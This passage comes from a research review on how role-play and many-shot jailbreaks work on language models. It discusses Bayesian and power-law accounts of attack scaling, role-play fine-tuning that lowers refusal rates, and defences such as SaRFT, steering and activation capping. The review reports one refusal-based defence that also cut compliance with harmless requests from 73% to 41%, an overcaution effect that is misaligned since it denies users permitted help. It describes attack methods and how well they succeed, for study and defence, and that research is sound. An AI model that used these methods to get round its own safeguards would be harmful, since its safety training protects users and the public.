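Another possibility is that later examples count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) keep the mixture in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, but let the evidence from n examples grow as n^(1−α) instead of n. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions answered by a speaker with a particular outlook, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that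 the model would answer the next question in keeping with that outlook. This probability followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against n^(1−α). Across the five outlooks, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

This change makes narrowing more useful than it was in the worked example. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, making a character a thousand times rarer would quadruple the length of the attack, from 14 examples to about 55, rather than doubling it as it would if every example counted equally. Even so, 55 examples is not many for a model whose context window can hold a whole novel.

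Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering the model towards the outlook shifted the curve so that fewer examples were needed, as a higher starting weight would. Examples and steering therefore both seem to add to the log-odds of the behaviour. We would expect this if both changed the model's estimate of who is speaking. But any direction that makes callous answers more likely would probably shift the curve, whether or not it represents a character.

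Other attempts to choose between the formulas have been inconclusive. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a mixture formula with a power law and two other curves on seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality tests and harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for the mixture and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between formulas were not statistically significant.

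One likely reason is that they scored the formulas on raw probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 hardly registers on that scale, but it lowers the NLL by 2.3. The formulas' shapes differ most where the probability is close to zero or one, so this test can miss much of the difference between them. The mixture formula also had an extra parameter that lets each example count for less than a full update. Arora and colleagues argue that the results are compatible with models updating by Bayes' rule, but they don't claim to have shown that models do so.

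Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training is more informative. The trained version started with a lower weight on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples, the weight approached its maximum in both versions. They take this as evidence that training makes harmful behaviour less likely at the start without weakening the model's ability to learn it from examples. The result also matches the finding by Anil and colleagues that training moves the intercept and not the slope. But in small models that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch, direct preference optimisation, a common training method, also changed what the model had learned about each behaviour. So training may not always change only the starting weight.

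Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the two-part theory to Qwen3-VL, a newer family of open models that read images as well as text. They collected internal states from the 8B model's responses to prompts with different sets of examples, then checked how many clusters best described them, using a standard criterion that penalises extra clusters. Two clusters had the lowest, and therefore best, score at 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

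Two clusters fit best, as the theory predicts, but many other theories predict this too. Most responses to a harmful question either refuse or comply, and these probably look different inside the model whatever produces them. The clusters could be two characters, or they could be the Assistant sometimes refusing and sometimes complying.

The theory also suggests defending models by adding harmless examples as counter-evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that adding eight of them to every prompt lowered the average benchmark score on ordinary tasks from 79.1 to 76.8 for the 30B model and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the 2B model. They therefore propose adding the examples only when a separate detector rates a request as moderately risky, and refusing when it rates the request as highly risky.

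### Learning from examples without a character

Even if the results fit the mixture theory perfectly, they wouldn't show whether many-shot prompting changes the character. The parts of the mixture are behaviours, and a behaviour can be as simple as a rule to answer every question. A model could put more and more weight on that rule while still playing the helpful Assistant, with the same manner and values.

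Anil and colleagues found that power laws also describe how models learn harmless tasks from examples, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. A model that gets better at trivia doesn't obviously change character. The researchers hypothesise that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as other learning from examples, and they show mathematically that a simplified version of one such mechanism can produce power laws. In this mechanism, which contains no representation of a speaker, the model finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and copies what came next.

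A shared curve is only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, because many different processes produce power laws. A defender of the character explanation could also extend it to the harmless tasks by saying that the examples reveal a speaker who is good at trivia. That may be true, but the explanation would then apply to every kind of learning from examples and wouldn't tell us anything specific about jailbreaks.

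Stronger evidence comes from tests in which the examples and the final question covered different topics. When Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 a long series of examples about discrimination and then asked for help with deception, the attack failed. When the examples came from every harmful category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. If the examples had given the model a generally malicious character, those about discrimination should have been enough, since someone who helps with discrimination would presumably help with a lie. The result fits better with the model learning how broadly to comply. A speaker who complies on one topic may be making a single exception, but refusal on a new topic becomes less likely once the speaker has complied on many.

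There is also weak evidence that the speaker remains the Assistant. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual labels for the user and the assistant with others, such as "Question" and "Answer". As the number of examples grew, the model's internal states at the new labels became more like its states at the usual ones. The model therefore seems to treat the fake speaker as if it had the Assistant's role in the conversation. This is some evidence against the fake speaker being a new character to the model, though it doesn't show that the speaker has the Assistant's values.

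A change of character is most plausible in the yes-or-no tests, because their examples show a whole outlook as well as a willingness to answer. The psychopathy test mixes statements a psychopath would accept with ones they would reject, so a model can't match the psychopath's answers by always saying yes. But it could still learn to pick the more callous answer without changing character. Asking harmless questions after the examples, as with role-play prompts, could show which has happened.

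### Training a model to ignore the examples

Anil and colleagues worried that if ordinary learning from examples causes many-shot jailbreaks, stopping the jailbreaks might damage a model's ability to learn from examples at all. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They first confirmed that the model follows the power law before any further training, then tried two defences.

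One defense was to strip the special role labels that mark who is speaking from the user's text, so that an attacker has to invent fake ones. The other was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks, with up to 65 examples of an assistant insulting the user or up to 49 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Each attack ended with a proper reply, and the model trained only on that reply. Half of the attacks used real role labels and half used fake ones. The rest of the conversations were ordinary ones and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

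The researchers tested the defences on three sets of harmful questions, two from sources they had not used in training, and on one set of insults. The table shows the percentage of inappropriate answers at the longest attack they tried, which had 28 examples for the third set and 48 for the others. Each figure is the average of two AI judges' verdicts.

| Test set | No defence | Labels stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
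|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated jailbreaks on all four sets. Stripping the labels worked on the harmful questions but not on the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping worked so well partly because a model this small has trouble parsing unfamiliar labels. Stripping might protect a larger model less, because it might recognise the fake conversation anyway.

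Unlike the training that Anil and colleagues tried, this fine-tuning changed the slope. Stripping the labels without fine-tuning gave slopes of −0.022, −0.003, −0.007 and −0.013 on the four sets, in the order of the table. Fine-tuning alone gave −0.011, 0.010, 0.002 and 0.001. A slope at or above zero means that adding examples no longer makes the harmful answer more likely. Using both defences left the slopes close to zero on the last three sets and raised the intercepts slightly, for example from 0.16 to 0.21 on the second.

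Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the attacks with fake labels in their training data. They found that without those attacks, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. Longer attacks in training may also have helped, since Anil and colleagues trained on no more than ten examples at a time.

Fine-tuning did little harm to normal learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at labelling digits as odd or even, a task it could only work out from examples. It refused fewer harmless requests than before, and its score on a standard test of conversation went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a change within the margin of error. The clearest decline was in long, friendly conversations. Both models' replies were acceptable, but when the judges compared them directly, they preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the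 fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

So a model can apparently learn to ignore examples of its own misbehaviour and still learn from other examples. In terms of the mixture theory, the training reduced how much each harmful example counts. The researchers didn't try to narrow the range of characters the model can play, but they also didn't measure whether the training changed it.

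They also tried to stop the model from taking the fake assistant's words as its own past behaviour, by steering it along directions meant to represent the difference between its own text and the user's. At low strengths this did nothing, and at high strengths it disrupted the attack but also ordinary learning from examples. The failure is hard to interpret, because the directions may not have captured who was speaking.

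None of these tests used prompts longer than 8,192 tokens, and current models accept far longer ones. On the first set of harmful questions, where the slope remained negative, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on the fine-tuned model at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They suggest that training on longer attacks might prevent this.

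## Are models that can play more characters easier to jailbreak?

A limited search found no study that measures the character range of several models and compares it with how often role-play attacks work on them. It found only indirect evidence. Some researchers have compared many models without measuring character range. Others have trained models to play characters better and checked whether the models became less safe, but playing one character better isn't the same as being able to play more of them.

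### Comparisons between models

Lu and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they measured both character range and the success of role-play attacks on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. But there are only six ways to rank three models, so a measure unrelated to jailbreaks would have a one in six chance of matching the ranking by attack success. Their two measures of range also rank the models differently, so choosing between them after seeing the results would raise that chance to one in three.

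In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared a much larger set of 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wanted to predict how easily a new model can be jailbroken without running thousands of attacks on it. They sent the models 2,622 prompts covering 11 categories of harm, plus a harmless category for comparison.

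Another model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The behavioural distance between models a and b over m prompts is

D(a, b) = √( (1/m) Σ dⱼ² )

where dⱼ is the distance between the two models' average embeddings on prompt j. If the models are 0.3 apart on one prompt and 0.4 apart on another, D is √((0.09 + 0.16) / 2), or about 0.35. Helm and colleagues then placed each model as a point in a space with eight dimensions, so that the distances between points matched these values as closely as possible. They predicted a new model's attack success rate from its position, using other models whose rates they already knew.

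The main test was to identify the quarter of models with the highest attack success rates. Helm and colleagues scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. With 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set, predictions from a model's position alone scored 0.87. Combining position with the attack success rate on the same 50 prompts raised this to 0.94.

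With 50 prompts, the combined prediction put 84% of its weight on the directly measured attack success rate, and adding the model's position reduced the average error by only about 0.3 percentage points. With just five prompts, adding position reduced the error by about 5 points. Harmless prompts worked about as well as those from a typical category of harm, so we can learn something about a model's resistance to jailbreaks from how it answers ordinary questions. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to predict that resistance from character range.

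However, these positions don't measure character range, because each model is a single point based on one answer per prompt with no system prompt. A model that can only play the Assistant would be at the same point as one that can also play 300 other characters, if their default answers were the same. The attacks were a general collection, not specifically role-play. The main judge counted any answer at least ten characters long as a success unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases, so a confused answer could count. This rule probably didn't distort the ranking of models much, because a chat-model judge gave a similar ranking on a subset of the prompts (a rank correlation of 0.87).

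In a second experiment, which is more relevant to characters, Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, including safety rules, instructions about tone, and roles to play. The attack success rate varied from 22.1% to 79.6%. The model's character range was the same throughout, so it can't explain this variation. Comparisons between models need to use the same system prompts for every model, because changing the prompt can change the rate by more than 50 percentage points, which could easily hide any effect of character range.

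Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, compared nine models on both role-play ability and safety. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, three of Qwen, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The role-play benchmark covers things like knowledge of the character, speaking style and memory of the conversation. The safety benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on topics such as offensiveness, bias and illegal activities. Tang and colleagues report a significant trade-off between role-play and safety in every model, but their calculation can't show this. They turned each model's average safety score S and role-play score U into two shares:

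safety share = e^S / (e^S + e^U)

role-play share = e^U / (e^S + e^U)

The shares always add up to 1, so a model with a higher safety share must have a lower role-play share. A model that scores 0.9 on both safety and role-play gets the same shares, 0.5 and 0.5, as a model that scores 0.1 on both, even though the first is better at both.

An ordinary correlation between the two scores would be more informative, but with nine models it would have to be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The safety questions are also poor evidence about jailbreaks because they test whether a model can recognise the safe answer. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models almost never refuse multiple-choice questions, even ones they often refuse in open-ended form.

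### Training a model on one character

Since we learn so little from comparing different models, it makes sense to take one model and change how well it plays characters. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a public set of dialogues for characters such as Po from *Kung Fu Panda*. The average role-play score, which measures how much of the wording of reference answers a model reproduces, rose from 19.62 to 27.32 out of 100. The refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

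They then trained three models on ten of the characters, using ordinary fine-tuning and SaRFT, a safer method of their own. The table gives averages over the ten characters. The plain requests come from three benchmarks, and the jailbreaks are five published attacks.

| Model and training | Role-play score | Plain harmful requests refused (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 21.5 | 95.1 | 78.8 |
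| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 26.6 | 73.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SaRFT | 26.9 | 87.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 18.8 | 94.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 26.4 | 81.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SaRFT | 26.3 | 92.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 19.9 | 98.1 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 28.6 | 91.4 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SaRFT | 28.7 | 95.2 | 39.5 |

All three models refused fewer plain requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but only Llama refused fewer jailbreaks on average. The averages combine very different attacks, so it helps to separate them. These are the refusal rates before and after ordinary fine-tuning, in percent:

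| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, which assigns an amoral character | 100 → 53.2 | 92 → 68.2 | 6 → 7.5 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks | 100 → 29.9 | 47 → 65.7 | 31 → 12.2 |
| GCG, which optimises a string of text | 90 → 56.6 | 88 → 75.8 | 90 → 71.8 |
| Cipher, which encodes the request | 75 → 48.8 | 0 → 20.0 | 25 → 77.5 |
| CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code | 29 → 42.0 | 1 → 7.0 | 0 → 0.7 |

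If role-play training makes models more vulnerable specifically to role-play, refusals of AIM should fall more than refusals of GCG, which needs no character. This happened on Llama and Qwen. Gemma already refused AIM only 6% of the time, so its rate could hardly fall. But refusals of GCG also fell on all three models, so at least some of the damage isn't specific to role-play. The models resisted coded requests better after the training, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was because they had become worse at decoding, in which case the improvement doesn't show that they became safer.

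The result for role-play attacks also depends on the training method. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Llama's role-play score was slightly higher than after full fine-tuning (27.6 against 26.6), but it refused AIM 92.6% of the time and GCG only 69.6% of the time. So a model can get better at role-play and still resist an attack that asks it to play a harmful character.

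Even the drop in refusals probably overstates the harm, because the judge only checked whether an answer explicitly rejected the question. In one published example, the fine-tuned Llama was playing Gaston, the hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. When the user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, the model joked and boasted about Gaston, which is a bad answer but gives an attacker nothing useful.

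More importantly, Zhao and colleagues trained each model on only one character and didn't check how many others it could still play. That number may have fallen, since Xiao and colleagues found that models trained for role-play covered less of the range of human personalities than the models they started from. If the same happened here, the models became less safe as their range narrowed, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

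The refusal rate depended heavily on the character. The copy trained to play the horror villain Freddy Krueger refused 23.5% of harmful requests, compared with 44.7% for Gaston, 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine. All four copies went through the same kind of training for a single role, so most of the difference probably comes from the characters' values and manner.

### How much of the damage is avoidable?

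SaRFT gives about the same role-play scores as ordinary fine-tuning, with a much smaller loss of refusal. It starts by finding the training answers most likely to make the model unsafe. For each answer, Zhao and colleagues compute two scores using the original model:

s_role = log [ P(answer | character description) / P(answer | no system prompt) ]

s_unsafe = log [ P(answer | character description and unsafe instructions) / P(answer | no system prompt) ]

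The unsafe instructions tell the model to ignore moral and legal limits. An answer counts as risky if s_unsafe is greater than s_role. Both scores have the same denominator, so this just means that the unsafe instructions make the answer more likely. On Llama, the method marked 40% of Freddy Krueger's answers as risky and 20% of Stephen Hawking's. Training then minimises

loss = imitation loss on all answers + λ × KL divergence on risky answers

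The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The model can therefore learn the character's style freely from most of the data but has to stay close to its original behaviour on the risky part.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the same penalty to randomly chosen answers. Llama's refusal rate on plain requests rose from 73.0% to 82.9%, compared with 87.1% for SaRFT, so about 70% of SaRFT's gain came from staying close to the original model on any part of the data. For jailbreaks, random selection hardly helped (46.4% refused, against 46.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 62.5% with SaRFT). The paper lists a λ of zero for four of the ten characters on Llama, which would make SaRFT identical to ordinary fine-tuning for those characters. Unless this is a misprint, the formula must be incomplete.

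Changing how the model picks its words, without retraining it, reduces its role-play ability more. One such method, ROSE, makes the model less likely to pick words that a prompt calling for unsafe answers would favour. Adding ROSE to the fine-tuned Llama restored its refusal rate on plain requests to 94.5%, but lowered its role-play score from 26.6 to 23.7, erasing more than half of the gain from fine-tuning.

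### Adding villains to the training data

Tang and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment on training data. They classed 21 of RoleBench's 95 characters as villains and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mixtures in which villains supplied 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the dialogues. Every mixture had 25,458 dialogues, so the amount of training stayed the same. As the villains' share rose, the model scored lower on questions about offensiveness and bias, and higher on character knowledge, speaking style and playing antisocial characters.

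This experiment is also a rough, unintended test of range. Going from 0% to 10% villains adds 21 characters to the 74 already in the data. Going from 10% to 50% presumably adds none, because 2,545 dialogues are enough to include all 21 villains. If the number of characters caused the decline in safety, most of it should come in the first step. Tang and colleagues describe a consistent decline across the mixtures, which fits better with the amount of villainous dialogue causing it. I don't put much weight on this, because the number of characters in the training data isn't the number a model can play, and the safety test was multiple choice.

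Their remedy also suggests that faithful role-play doesn't have to make a model less safe. They trained models to write two target scores before each reply, one for how well the reply should fit the character and one for how safe it should be. The models learned to set a higher safety target when the user's message was likely to provoke a harmful reply from a villain. In an optional stage, the researchers generated 20 replies to each of 4,886 villain prompts and trained the model on those that a safety scorer rated highly.

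On Llama 3 8B, the full method averaged 0.649 for safety and 0.633 for role-play, compared with 0.550 and 0.593 for ordinary fine-tuning. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the target scores alone raised the safety average from 0.645 to 0.680 and the role-play average from 0.673 to 0.711. Adding the extra stage raised safety further, to 0.722, but lowered role-play to 0.644.

### Mild roles and reminders of being an AI

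Villains may do damage because of what they say, so harmless roles are a useful comparison. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on harmless questions about medicine and about Singapore. In some versions of the data, every question came with an instruction to answer as a medical professional or a tourist guide.

The Singapore answers came from GPT-4, and thousands of them include phrases such as "as an AI". The researchers removed these phrases from one version. They also suspected that layout affects safety, so they had another model rewrite some answers in a different layout without changing the meaning. The medical answers became lists, while the Singapore answers lost most of their structure. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 5,000 harmful questions combined with published attacks.

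| Training data | Role instruction | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 36.7 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| Singapore, with reminders | No | 33.5 | 91.6 | 75.0 |
| Singapore, with reminders | Yes | 37.4 | 87.9 | 68.6 |
| Singapore, reminders removed | No | 90.4 | 94.0 | 83.2 |
| Singapore, reminders removed | Yes | 96.4 | 94.7 | 89.7 |
| Medical, original layout | No | 77.3 | 97.7 | 86.4 |
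| Medical, original layout | Yes | 95.8 | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| Medical, as lists | No | 45.7 | 87.3 | 76.9 |
| Medical, as lists | Yes | 70.3 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

(The Singapore rows use the rewritten layout. The researchers also compared the role instruction on the original layout, with similar results.)

The role instruction made Llama less safe in all five comparisons, by 12 percentage points on average. It made Mistral and Qwen2 safer in some cases and less safe in others, and the average effect was less than one point. Mistral gave unsafe answers to 94% of the attacks before any further training, so the role instruction had little room to make it worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may not reappear if the training is repeated.

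The reminders mattered far more for Llama than the role instruction. Removing them raised its share of unsafe answers from 33.5% to 90.4% under attack, and from 3.1% to 39.3% without one. With the reminders present, adding a role instruction raised the share by only about four points. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the reminders strengthen the model's identity as an AI and so protect its safety training. This would fit the persona selection model, since answers that call the speaker an AI are evidence that the speaker is still the Assistant.

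Another possible explanation is that removing these reminders also removes practice at politely declining, since many of the reminders appear where GPT-4 explains that it can't give up-to-date information. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the apologies but deleting the references to AI, or by adding "as an AI" to answers that fully comply.

Training a model on a single mild role provides little evidence about the effect of range, because a model that learns to answer as a tourist guide could already play one. The training may have made the model less likely to default to the Assistant, which is closer to a change in role susceptibility.

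### What else could explain a link

Even if models that can play more characters turn out to be easier to jailbreak, their range might not be the cause, because models also differ in other ways that affect both their range and how easy they are to jailbreak.

Capability may affect both a model's character range and how easily it is jailbroken. A more capable model probably knows more about how different people talk and is better at understanding a complicated attack. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compares small models' vulnerability with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Models with higher scores complied less often with direct harmful requests, but more often with a carefully worded attack that disguises its intent. Scores had no clear relationship with vulnerability to one attack that escalates over several turns. Capability could therefore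 make character range look harmful when researchers test disguised attacks and protective when they test plain requests. Researchers would have to measure capability separately, because a model's size is a poor guide to its range. In the data from Xiao and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 covered more of the human personality range than the 32-billion-parameter version.

Following instructions well could have a similar effect. A model that does what its prompt asks will play more of the characters on a researcher's list, and it will also follow more of the instructions in a role-play jailbreak. Safety training could create the same correlation if it makes a model refuse both harmful requests and requests to play villains. A measure of range that includes villains would then partly measure refusal too.

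Some models are also more willing to answer any request, harmful or not. Helm and colleagues tried to defend models by adding one example of a refusal to each prompt. For each of 23 models, they chose the example that worked best and then tried it on other models. An example chosen for the most similar model in their map cut attack success by 32.7 points on average, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for another model from the same provider. With the chat-model judge, the difference was smaller, at 22.1 points compared with 21.2. But the 23 models' compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 73% to 41%. On new attacks, attack success fell by about as much as harmless compliance. A lower attack success rate can therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer, which has nothing to do with characters.

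For commercial models, the result may come from a content filter rather than the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of zero in the same study, but most of its responses were short blocking messages from a content filter. A provider could add or remove such a filter without changing the range of characters the model can play.

Training experiments avoid most of these problems because they compare versions of the same model, but fine-tuning can weaken safety whatever the data contain. Li, Chen and colleagues found that training Llama on Python code raised its rate of unsafe answers under attack from 36.7% to 73.4%, and training it on science and mathematics questions raised the rate to 57.3%. Neither dataset is about playing characters. When the researchers rewrote the answers in the training data as itemised lists, the rates were 36.7% for code and 32.2% for science and mathematics,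 so the original layout seems to have caused most of the increase.

Role-play data is especially likely to have this problem because characters tend to give short, informal replies. Zhao and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the original ones, which hadn't been trained on short, informal replies of any kind. Some of the fall in refusals could therefore come from the style of the data. Training a copy of the model on equally short, informal replies from the Assistant would show how much.

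### What an adequate test would look like

A comparison between models needs many more than three of them. The usual formula for the number of models needed to detect a correlation r is

n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r) )² + 3

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 29 models. For a correlation of 0.3, it gives about 85.

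Controlling for capability could raise the number a lot. Suppose range and attack success have a correlation of 0.5, and capability has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The correlation that remains after controlling for capability is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22

Detecting that would take about 160 models. Models from the same provider also share data and training methods, so ten versions of Qwen give less evidence than ten unrelated models.

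The measurement seems affordable. Researchers could assign each model 100 harmless characters, ask each character 50 everyday questions three times, and compute the effective dimension of the average answers. This would take about 1.2 million answers for 82 models. Helm and colleagues spent about $1,000 on about 1.5 million calls to commercial services for their defence experiment, although longer answers or newer models would cost more. Leaving villains out of the range measure would avoid counting refusal twice. Researchers should measure role susceptibility separately, for example by asking each character who it is.

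Researchers would then run role-play attacks on every model, along with attacks that need no character, such as text optimised to get past a model's safeguards. If a wider range of characters makes a model easier to jailbreak by giving attackers more characters to use, range should predict the success of role-play attacks better than that of the other attacks. If it predicts both equally well, the cause is more likely to be a general weakness that models with a wide range also tend to have.

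Researchers should also compare trying many characters once each with trying one character the same total number of times, so that extra attempts don't look like a benefit of variety. Under the hypothesis, variety should help more with models that can play a wider range of characters. I think this is the most useful comparison, because capability and weak safety training should raise success in both conditions.

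A training experiment would give stronger evidence about cause. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on dialogues from one, ten, 100 and 1,000 decent characters, keeping the number of dialogues, the questions, the length and the layout the same. They would train another copy on equally short and informal dialogues in the Assistant's voice. They would need to train each version several times and check that the range had widened, since training on characters can narrow it.

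If role-play attacks succeed more often against copies trained on more characters, the range of characters is probably responsible. If all the character-trained copies become equally vulnerable but the Assistant copy doesn't, the likely cause is learning to speak as somebody else. If the Assistant copy becomes just as vulnerable, the likely cause is fine-tuning in general. Replacing a few of the 100 decent characters with villains would then show how much the vulnerability depends on who the characters are.

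## Does holding a model to one character lower attack success?

If role-play attacks succeed by moving a model away from the Assistant, they should fail more often when something prevents that move. Researchers have tried adjusting a model's activations while it runs and training a model further until a chosen character becomes its default.

### Steering towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues steered Gemma, Qwen and Llama along the Assistant Axis and tested them on the 1,100 role-play jailbreaks described earlier. Without steering, the jailbreaks got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant significantly lowered this rate, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models.

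Most of the time, the steered model still answered but redirected the user to something harmless. Llama, playing an environmental extremist, recommended boycotts and complaints to regulators instead of sabotage. Gemma, playing a student who cheats, kept speaking as a student but suggested tutors and better time management. In a less clear case, when the user asked a criminal character how it chose its victims, the steered Qwen gave bland recruitment advice but still mentioned finding people "who may be vulnerable". The measured drop in attack success therefore depends partly on how the judge scores vague answers like this.

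A separate team, Yoo, Rozen and Harris, got a similar result on Qwen 3 32B with a different attack. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), they combined the role-play attack AIM with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering the model towards the Assistant cut the share of answers that gave clear and useful harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering it away from the Assistant raised the share only to 57.7%, perhaps because the attack had already moved the model most of the way in that direction.

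### Activation capping

Constant steering shifts every activation, even in an ordinary chat where the model is already answering as the Assistant. Anthropic, in its own summary of the research, warns that this could damage the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls below a set floor on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

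Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the floor. If τ is 2 and the position is −1, the minimum is −3. Subtracting −3v moves the activation three units toward the Assistant, to position 2. If the position is 5, the minimum is 0 and the activation does not change.

The update changes the state only along the axis. In the earlier two-number example, the axis was (0.6, 0.8) and the state (1, 2) had position 2.2 along the axis. A floor of 4 would move that state to (2.08, 3.44), which has position 4. Its position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at 0.4.

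Lu and colleagues chose the floor by measuring where 912,000 earlier responses, some as the Assistant and some in other roles, fell along the axis. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these responses, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. Capping had a useful effect only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

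The chosen floor is close to the position of the Assistant's average response. Individual tokens vary around that average, so many probably fall below the floor even in an ordinary chat. Capping may therefore make frequent small corrections in any chat, as well as larger ones when a user tries a jailbreak.

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without reducing performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%, which matches the rates in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article reports a fall from 83% to 41% for Qwen and from 65% to 33% for Llama. It also reports small gains on some benchmarks, such as a rise from 81% to 83% on mathematics for Qwen.

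Both figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests. Even a 60% cut would leave rates of about 33% for Qwen and 26% for Llama, many times higher than for questions without a jailbreak.

An attacker can also try again, so capping that leaves a 33% success rate slows them down more than it stops them. If each attempt had an independent 33% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 70% of the time, which is more than a single attempt achieves on the uncapped Llama. The real figure would be lower, since some requests would fail every time.

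### The capped model still plays the part

Lu and colleagues' case study suggests that capping can make a model refuse harmful requests while still letting it play other characters. They assigned Qwen the role of an information broker who deals in insider trading, and its position on the Assistant Axis dropped as it answered unethical requests. Questions about the character's background moved it further from the Assistant, while requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

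This is only one conversation, but it illustrates how attack success can fall even when the model can still play the same characters, if those characters become less willing to do harm.

One possible explanation is that the axis represents the traits of decent professionals as well as the identity of an AI. Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which had not been trained as the Assistant, along axes taken from their post-trained versions. The base models became more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly, kind or helpful. A floor on the axis might therefore make a model playing a broker behave more decently without taking it out of the role.

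Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found compatible evidence in Gemma 3 4B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features that are often easier to interpret. They compared the features active when the model answered as the Assistant, when it played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story. Of the roughly 200 comparable features they kept at a middle layer, 44 were prominent both for the Assistant and in role-play, so an assigned character seems to be built partly from the Assistant rather than replacing it. Strengthening or weakening some features also made characters adopt the Assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help, without losing their own identities. The capped broker behaved similarly.

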